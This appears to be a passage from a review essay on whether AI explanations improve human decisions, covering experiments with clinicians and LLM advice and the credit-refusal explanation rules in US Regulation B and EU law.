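*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Each effect size expresses one comparison in standard deviations, so that results from different tasks can be averaged. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

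The relative ability of the person and the AI mattered much more. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. One of the experiments shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same procedure and a 73% accurate model for two tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
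|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a model's advice. This fits with people needing some knowledge of their own to judge a model's reasons.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, and found the same overall pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people or AI alone by 0.35. This time, systems that gave explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone (p = 0.002).

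This is the most favourable large-scale result for explanations, but it doesn't show that they caused the improvement. The experiments with explanations may also have differed in their tasks, participants or systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by people. Improvement over people alone also rises when people simply follow a better system more often. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching benefit of explanations when the comparison is with the better of the person and the AI.

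### Factory inspectors and clinicians

Explanations have greatly improved professionals' decisions in some experiments. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), workers at an electronics factory made 9,600 assessments of whether products were defective. Workers who saw heatmaps with the model's advice had a median error rate five times lower than those who saw the advice alone. Heatmaps also improved performance in a second experiment, on a medical visual inspection task.

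A heatmap on a product has an advantage over highlighted words in a review because it shows the worker where to look for a scratch or a missing part. If nothing is wrong there, the worker has good reason to doubt the model.

However, heatmaps don't always help experts read images. In a study described by the medical imaging review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, possibly because SmoothGrad marks the pixels the model's score is sensitive to, which may not form a visible abnormality that a surgeon can check.

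The choice of test cases can also make explanations look better than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, so anything that increased agreement with the advice would have increased accuracy. The paper notes that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance.

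There is still little strong evidence about professionals. The medical imaging review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 118 participants understood and trusted counterfactual explanations more than those from LIME and LRP, but they were not medical experts. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used participants without relevant expertise, and seven used simulated advice instead of a real model's.

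### Can people check the advice?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, offer a simple account of when explanations work. In their view, an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Their main example is a task in which people have to decide whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the model only answers "yes", checking the answer means solving the maze. If it also draws the path, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path is slow, but checking one is fast. (The check works in only one direction, because a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that no other path exists.)

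Feature attributions rarely let people check whether a model's prediction is correct. If a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend and gives a high attribution to age, the judge learns that age influenced the prediction but still can't tell whether this defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld therefore regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to this kind of decision, though it may still matter for finding faults in a model.

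They support the account with 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the model's answer, and all five showed complementary performance, meaning that people and the model together did better than either alone. None of these explanations was a feature attribution. In the other 24, the explanations did not let people verify the answer, and 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did show it, but people and the model had also achieved it without explanations.

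However, Fok and Weld could see the studies' results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The five successful studies also used tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, that differed from those in most of the other studies, which may explain some of the difference in results.

Guo and colleagues reply that information can improve a decision without revealing whether a particular answer is right. For example, a warning that the model is often unreliable may lead a doctor to rely more on her own examination. This is a valid objection to the claim that only verifiable explanations can help. But their reanalysis contains no clear case in which an unverifiable attribution helped people catch a model's errors, and people following the model more often can explain the gains in the fake-review experiment. Fok and Weld's account therefore remains a useful guide to which explanations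 are likely to work, even if it isn't a strict rule.

People also may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiment that Fok and Weld cite, studied how explanations affect the effort of checking. As Raees and Papangelis describe it, people weigh this effort against the benefit of a correct answer. For example, people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a mistake could mean sending an unprofessional e-mail to their boss than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet.

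Participants in the fake-review experiment had little to gain from catching the model's errors. Lai and Tan paid them 5 cents per review and a bonus of 2 cents for each correct answer. The model was wrong about 13% of the reviews, so a participant who caught every error would have earned 0.13 × 2 = 0.26 cents more per review than one who always followed the model, or about 5 cents more over all 20 reviews. Professionals often have much more at stake, so they may accept wrong advice less readily than online workers do in experiments.

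Cognitive forcing can counter this tendency by making people think about the case before they accept the advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that improved appropriate reliance, and they list feature-based explanations among those that had no effect. However, cognitive forcing requires more effort from the user.

### Written explanations

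Large language models can explain their advice in fluent sentences, which are easier to read than a list of attributions. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that these explanations have much the same weakness.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. The participants had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers. GPT-5.1 advised them based on photographs and technical specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that exactly a quarter of its advice was wrong. Some participants also saw written explanations. Separately, some saw the model's individual assessments of the photographs and the specifications as well as its overall advice.

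| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| Written explanation | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall advice only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 74.7% | 35.8% |

The first two rows compare the same participants as the last two, grouped differently. Explanations significantly increased how often people followed correct advice, but did not help them override wrong advice. The rate of overriding wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be due to chance. Because the advice was usually right, explanations still raised the share of correct decisions by about 3 percentage points. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have reached by always following the model.

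Showing the separate assessments also raised accuracy by about 2 points, though the increase was not statistically significant, but it made people significantly worse at catching errors. If the model had been right only half the time and people had reacted the same way, showing the separate assessments would have slightly lowered accuracy.

Participants also misread agreement between the two assessments. The researchers made the advice equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed. People followed the advice more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree didn't change their decisions.

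Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a person earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o supplied its own predictions, and three of the four groups in each task also received a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation from it.

None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. People followed the model more often with neutral explanations than with none, and in an exploratory analysis, much of this increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, but people took longer to decide after reading them. Among participants who saw only the prediction, 30% were more accurate than the model, compared with 23% of those who saw either kind of persuasive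 explanation, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Access to evidence may be more useful than a better-written explanation. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people saw a language model's verdicts on factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage.

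Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. This fits the idea that people benefit from being able to check an answer. But all three groups had the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how much they helped.

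People also seem to have read the explanations instead of checking some of the documents. Of those without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. This didn't noticeably increase over-reliance here, but it could if the explanations were persuasive and wrong.

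### What clinicians say they need

Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The AI experts focused on giving users technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians cared less about how a system worked internally than about whether its output was relevant to their patients, what they should do in response, and how it fitted into their existing work. They valued new insights that suited the clinical context, and some learned what a system could do by experimenting with it.

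A heatmap meets few of these needs by itself. It may show which part of a scan raised the score, but not whether a doctor should order another test or how often the model is wrong for similar patients. Clinicians' needs also differed with their roles and the situation, so a single explanation is unlikely to suit everyone in a hospital.

Giving clinicians what they ask for may not improve their decisions either. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier work in which clinicians preferred to weigh separate findings themselves rather than receive a system's combined advice. But in the used-car experiment, separate assessments made people worse at catching errors. Doctors may use separate findings better, because they know far more about scans than most people know about car prices. This would have to be tested on cases that include wrong advice.

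The clinicians interviewed by Mingels and Penders largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but they also reported having little legal or organisational support when a system's output was uncertain or wrong. No explanation can solve this problem, because a doctor who correctly doubts a prediction still needs the time and authority to act on it.

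## What can an explanation do for a person affected by a decision?

Someone refused a loan can't overrule the decision the way a doctor can overrule a model's advice, and the explanation usually comes from the bank that refused them. They may want to know which facts lowered their score, or what they could change to get approved, which is called recourse. They may also want grounds to contest the decision, for instance because the bank used a wrong figure or discriminated against them.

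An explanation can provide one of these without the others. It may correctly give a bankruptcy four years ago as the reason for a refusal, but nobody can undo the bankruptcy. A list of steps towards approval may be accurate and still not show that the bank demands more of women than of men.

### The largest reason may not be the remedy

Suppose a lender adds up points and approves anyone with at least 590. Everyone starts with 540. Income adds 2 points per €1,000, up to 100 points. A missed payment in the past year subtracts 40 points, and a credit card balance near the card's limit subtracts 30. An applicant who earns €25,000, has missed a payment and has nearly reached her card's limit scores 540 + 50 − 40 − 30 = 520.

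The table compares her with two approved customers who have no missed payments and a low balance. One earns €50,000 and scores 640, and the other earns €30,000 and scores 600.

| Factor | Attribution, reference earning €50,000 | Attribution, reference earning €30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −50 | −10 |
| Missed payment | −40 | −40 |
| Card balance | −30 | −30 |
| Total | −120 | −80 |

Income has the largest attribution in the first column. But income earns at most 100 points, so no salary would bring the applicant above 570, and the lender would still refuse her. With no missed payment and a low balance, she would reach 590 on her present income.

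The −50 is correct. The score is a sum of points, so occlusion and Shapley values both give −50. This figure describes how she differs from a customer who earns €50,000, not how she could reach 590. In the second column, income falls from first place to last, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same.

A counterfactual explanation describes a way to reach 590, but there are several:

- a low balance and no missed payment, on her present income
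- a low balance and an income of €45,000
- no missed payment and an income of €40,000

She can pay down the card, but she can't remove the missed payment until a year has passed, unless the lender recorded it by mistake. In that case, she has grounds to contest the decision. If the lender also counted years with the same employer, moving to a better-paid job might lower her score. The advice holds only while the lender keeps the same scorecard.

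### What US lenders must disclose

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) Regulation B, requires the lender either to give specific reasons, including the principal ones, or to tell applicants that they can request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards.

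The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if its connection with repayment may be unclear to the applicant. Listing the key factors behind a credit score isn't enough either, because these don't count as reasons for the lender's own decision. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. The interpretation sets no fixed number of reasons, though it says more than four are unlikely to help.

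The applicant in the example might therefore receive a notice that lists "income, missed payment, card balance", with no points and no pass mark. She would learn the reasons for the decision and, if she has never missed a payment, which one to dispute, but not what would be enough for approval.

In 2022, the CFPB issued a circular confirming that the duty to give accurate reasons applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Shanklin and colleagues report that it also withdrew a related circular from 2023. America's Credit Unions notes in *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* that the CFPB described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". The regulation and its official interpretation remain in force, and neither makes an exception for complex models.

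A more recent change affects what applicants can do with the reasons. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* describes a final rule of April 22, 2026, which removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. In the CFPB's view, the underlying law does not cover practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, but it is unclear whether courts will agree with that view, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. If they do, an applicant who learns that her postcode lowered her score will find it harder to complain about this under that law, even if the postcode closely tracks race.

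### How one bank would choose the reasons

The regulation lets lenders choose how to select the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a method proposed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method first groups related features into factors that a lender can name in a notice, such as "credit history" for several measures of past borrowing. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

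The procedure allows several reference profiles. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a strong profile, which sets every feature to a favourable value at the 75th percentile. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile near the pass mark instead. The notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and comparison with a profile near the pass mark shows applicants where they fell short of qualifying. In the scorecard example, switching to such a profile moved the two factors that would together secure approval to the top of the list.

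They also find some support in the official interpretation, which accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. But the interpretation equally accepts a comparison with the average of all applicants, so the regulation permits a reference near the pass mark without requiring one.

The law gives less guidance on interactions between features. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card use raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

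| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if this factor alone were corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the figure for card use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either factor in the notice.

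Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case. Like occlusion, though, it would give no credit to redundant factors, such as two faults that each trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice give a reason not to use the Shapley ranking in some cases, but they don't supply a rule to replace it.

The two methods in the official interpretation don't supply one either. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average score on that factor. This assumes that each factor has its own score, as on a scorecard. In a model with interactions, someone has to decide how to produce those separate scores, and attribution methods differ in how they do it.

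### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

European law ties the explanation more closely to contesting the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a fully automated decision with significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22, February 27, 2025).

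A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked about the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that showed very good credit standing and said it had weighted certain data about her equally. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check Dun & Bradstreet's answer.

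The CJEU instead required the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used. It reasoned that the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However, the national court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), repeats that suggestion.

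Such a statement sounds like a counterfactual explanation, but the judgment doesn't specify how many alternatives the company must give or how to choose them. In the scorecard example, any one of the three seems to qualify.

The judgment also requires a company that considers the information a trade secret to show it to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

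A German court has since required more detail. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Regional Court of Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to disclose the weight of each piece of data and what the score would have been without it. The second figure is an occlusion attribution, so it can make a piece of data look harmless when other data carries the same information, and it depends on what the bureau substitutes for the removed data.

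Article 18 of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 20, 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. This includes, as Bauer and colleagues quote it, a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, covering its logic and risks. Consumers can also give their own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even when the processing is only partly automated, so a bank can't avoid them by having an employee sign off on each refusal. Because this is a directive, consumers rely on the national laws that implement it.

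Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, in credit and other areas. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness generally count as high-risk. Most of the Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and for some of them to August 2, 2028. The effect on Article 86 is less clear, because it is a right of the affected person rather than a duty attached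 to the system. Since it covers only high-risk systems, applicants probably can't count on it before December 2027.

### When the provider chooses the explanation

When a developer uses an attribution to find a fault, everyone involved wants the attribution to be right. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) calls this a cooperative context. A loan refusal is an adversarial context, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the bank, and the bank writes it knowing this.

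Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that the owner of a discriminatory model can deceive people by making it yield harmless-looking explanations. But a provider may not need to deceive anyone. Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are so ambiguous that the provider can choose a convenient one without anyone noticing.

The lender in the scorecard example could do this using only true statements. It could compare the applicant with a high earner and report income as the main reason. It could tell her to earn €45,000 and pay down her card, without mentioning that her present income would be enough if she had a clean record. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could also choose reference data that hide the influence of gender. In the extreme case, reference data containing only women would give gender an attribution of zero for every woman, however heavily the model penalises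 women.

Testing an explanation is unlikely to reveal that it was chosen because it was convenient. According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner can at best check whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and convenient explanations also pass that check. An examiner who can run the model freely would do better to test its decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They therefore call local post-hoc explanations "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial contexts.

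An explanation can help a person contest a factual error. If a notice lists a missed payment as the reason for a rejection and the applicant has never missed one, she can show this with her bank statements, without access to the model. An explanation is much less useful for proving discrimination. To show that a bank treats women worse, one has to compare many similar men and women, and a single applicant has only her own explanation. Even a large negative attribution for gender wouldn't prove that the bank treats women worse, since the contribution of the same feature can differ from one applicant to the next.

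Freiesleben and colleagues (2026) argue that an explanation is not enough to contest a decision. An applicant may understand exactly how the model reached its score and still believe the score is wrong about her, perhaps because she missed a payment while in hospital. To make that case, she needs evidence about herself and someone with the authority to consider it.

### Explanations that leave less to choose

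In a dispute, counterfactuals have an advantage over attributions because each is a definite claim about the model that anyone who can run the model can check. An applicant who meets the conditions can also apply again. The lender could be required to give several counterfactuals so that it can't pick a single convenient one. DiCE, a method that Bauer and colleagues describe, searches for a set of counterfactuals that all achieve the desired outcome, stay close to the original input and differ from one another. In their example, an applicant with a score of 640 could pass 700 by raising his income from 40,000 to 60,000, by cutting his card use from 85% to 30% of the limit, or by having fewer new accounts and a longer credit history.

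Several counterfactuals cover only a few of the possible changes, and the lender may leave out those that reveal an illegal pattern. Cheon and colleagues (2025) instead propose scores for how far changing a feature can change the outcome. A simple version would be the share of a feature's attainable values that lead to approval while everything else stays the same. In the scorecard example, all three factors would score zero, because no single change brings the applicant's total to 590. Knowing this would be more useful to her than learning that income "contributed" −50. If she had no missed payment, her total would be 560, and she could get approval either by paying down the card or by earning at least €40,000.

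A score of this kind depends on which values count as attainable, and someone has to decide that for each feature. It also describes only the model. Neither the score nor a counterfactual assures the applicant of anything unless the lender commits to honouring the result when she returns.

### Access to the model

An independent expert with access to the model could search for the omitted counterfactuals and compare how the model treats different groups. Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, therefore criticise the CJEU for not giving applicants the underlying formula. Most applicants couldn't use it, but an expert acting for them could explain it in terms they understand. If only the scoring company can compute counterfactuals, they argue, it may pick those that make its decisions look good. A law article on the *Dun & Bradstreet* case makes a similar point and calls the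 ruling a "pyrrhic victory for contestation". The judgment doesn't forbid companies from disclosing a formula, but few will volunteer one they consider a trade secret.

Courts and authorities can see more than the applicant, but their powers differ between countries. Bauer and colleagues explain that in Austria the data protection authority can examine secret material without showing it to the applicant. In Germany, applicants have to enforce their rights in the civil courts, where confidentiality orders can keep the material from outsiders but not from the other party. A company may therefore reveal its model to the person suing it, even if it wins. Judges also rarely have the expertise to decide whether a set of attributions describes a model adequately.

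Another solution is to use a model that needs no post-hoc explanation. With the full scorecard, the applicant could work out every way to reach 590 herself. Bordt and colleagues conclude that if a society doesn't want lenders to have any discretion over explanations, it has to forbid black-box models and use interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

Simple models can also disadvantage applicants. Bauer and colleagues point out that they may fail to recognise reliable borrowers among recent migrants, young adults and others with a short credit history, while complex models can draw on more kinds of data. An applicant refused by a simple model might prefer to be approved by a complex one, even if nobody could explain the decision. Interpretable models can also be unfair, although their unfairness is easier to find. A model described as simple may still be hard to read. The German credit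 bureau Schufa says it uses only logistic regression and boosted trees, but a boosted model can contain hundreds of trees. Schufa offers consumers a simplified explanation in an app and gives the full details only to data protection authorities.

### A standard report from an intermediary

*Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring* (Bauer, Franke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an accredited intermediary, rather than the lender, choose how to explain credit decisions. The intermediary would get secure access to the model and the necessary data, and write two standard reports. The applicant's report would combine feature contributions with realistic counterfactuals and state their limits. The supervisor's report would describe which features the model relies on overall, how stable the explanations are, and how the model treats different groups. This division makes sense because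 discrimination appears in how the model treats many applicants, rather than in one person's explanation.

The intermediary would have its own conflicts of interest, particularly if lenders paid for its reports. Bauer and colleagues (2025) would bar it from designing models for clients whose explanations it certifies, and would scrutinise it more closely if it depended on a few large clients. The lender would remain responsible for its decisions. They also considered a public agency, which would be more independent but might be slower and short of expertise.

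A lender that uses SHAP to explain a decision may breach data protection law. SHAP needs reference data, which often come from records of past customers that the lender collected for another purpose, and the GDPR restricts such reuse. Bauer and colleagues call this a "compliance trap", because a lender may break one rule by following another. The Bayreuth court seems to have assumed that such calculations are lawful, but it did not address the conflict. The 2026 proposal calls for regulators to clarify it.

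Standard reports would stop each lender from choosing the reference input or counterfactual that suits it, but whoever writes the standard would still have to decide whether to compare applicants with the average customer or with one who barely passed, how to divide the effects of interactions among features, and which changes count as realistic. The proposal leaves these questions open and recommends pilot programmes. It suggests measuring their success partly by the rate at which contested decisions are resolved, which would show more about the value of the reports than whether applicants say they understand them.
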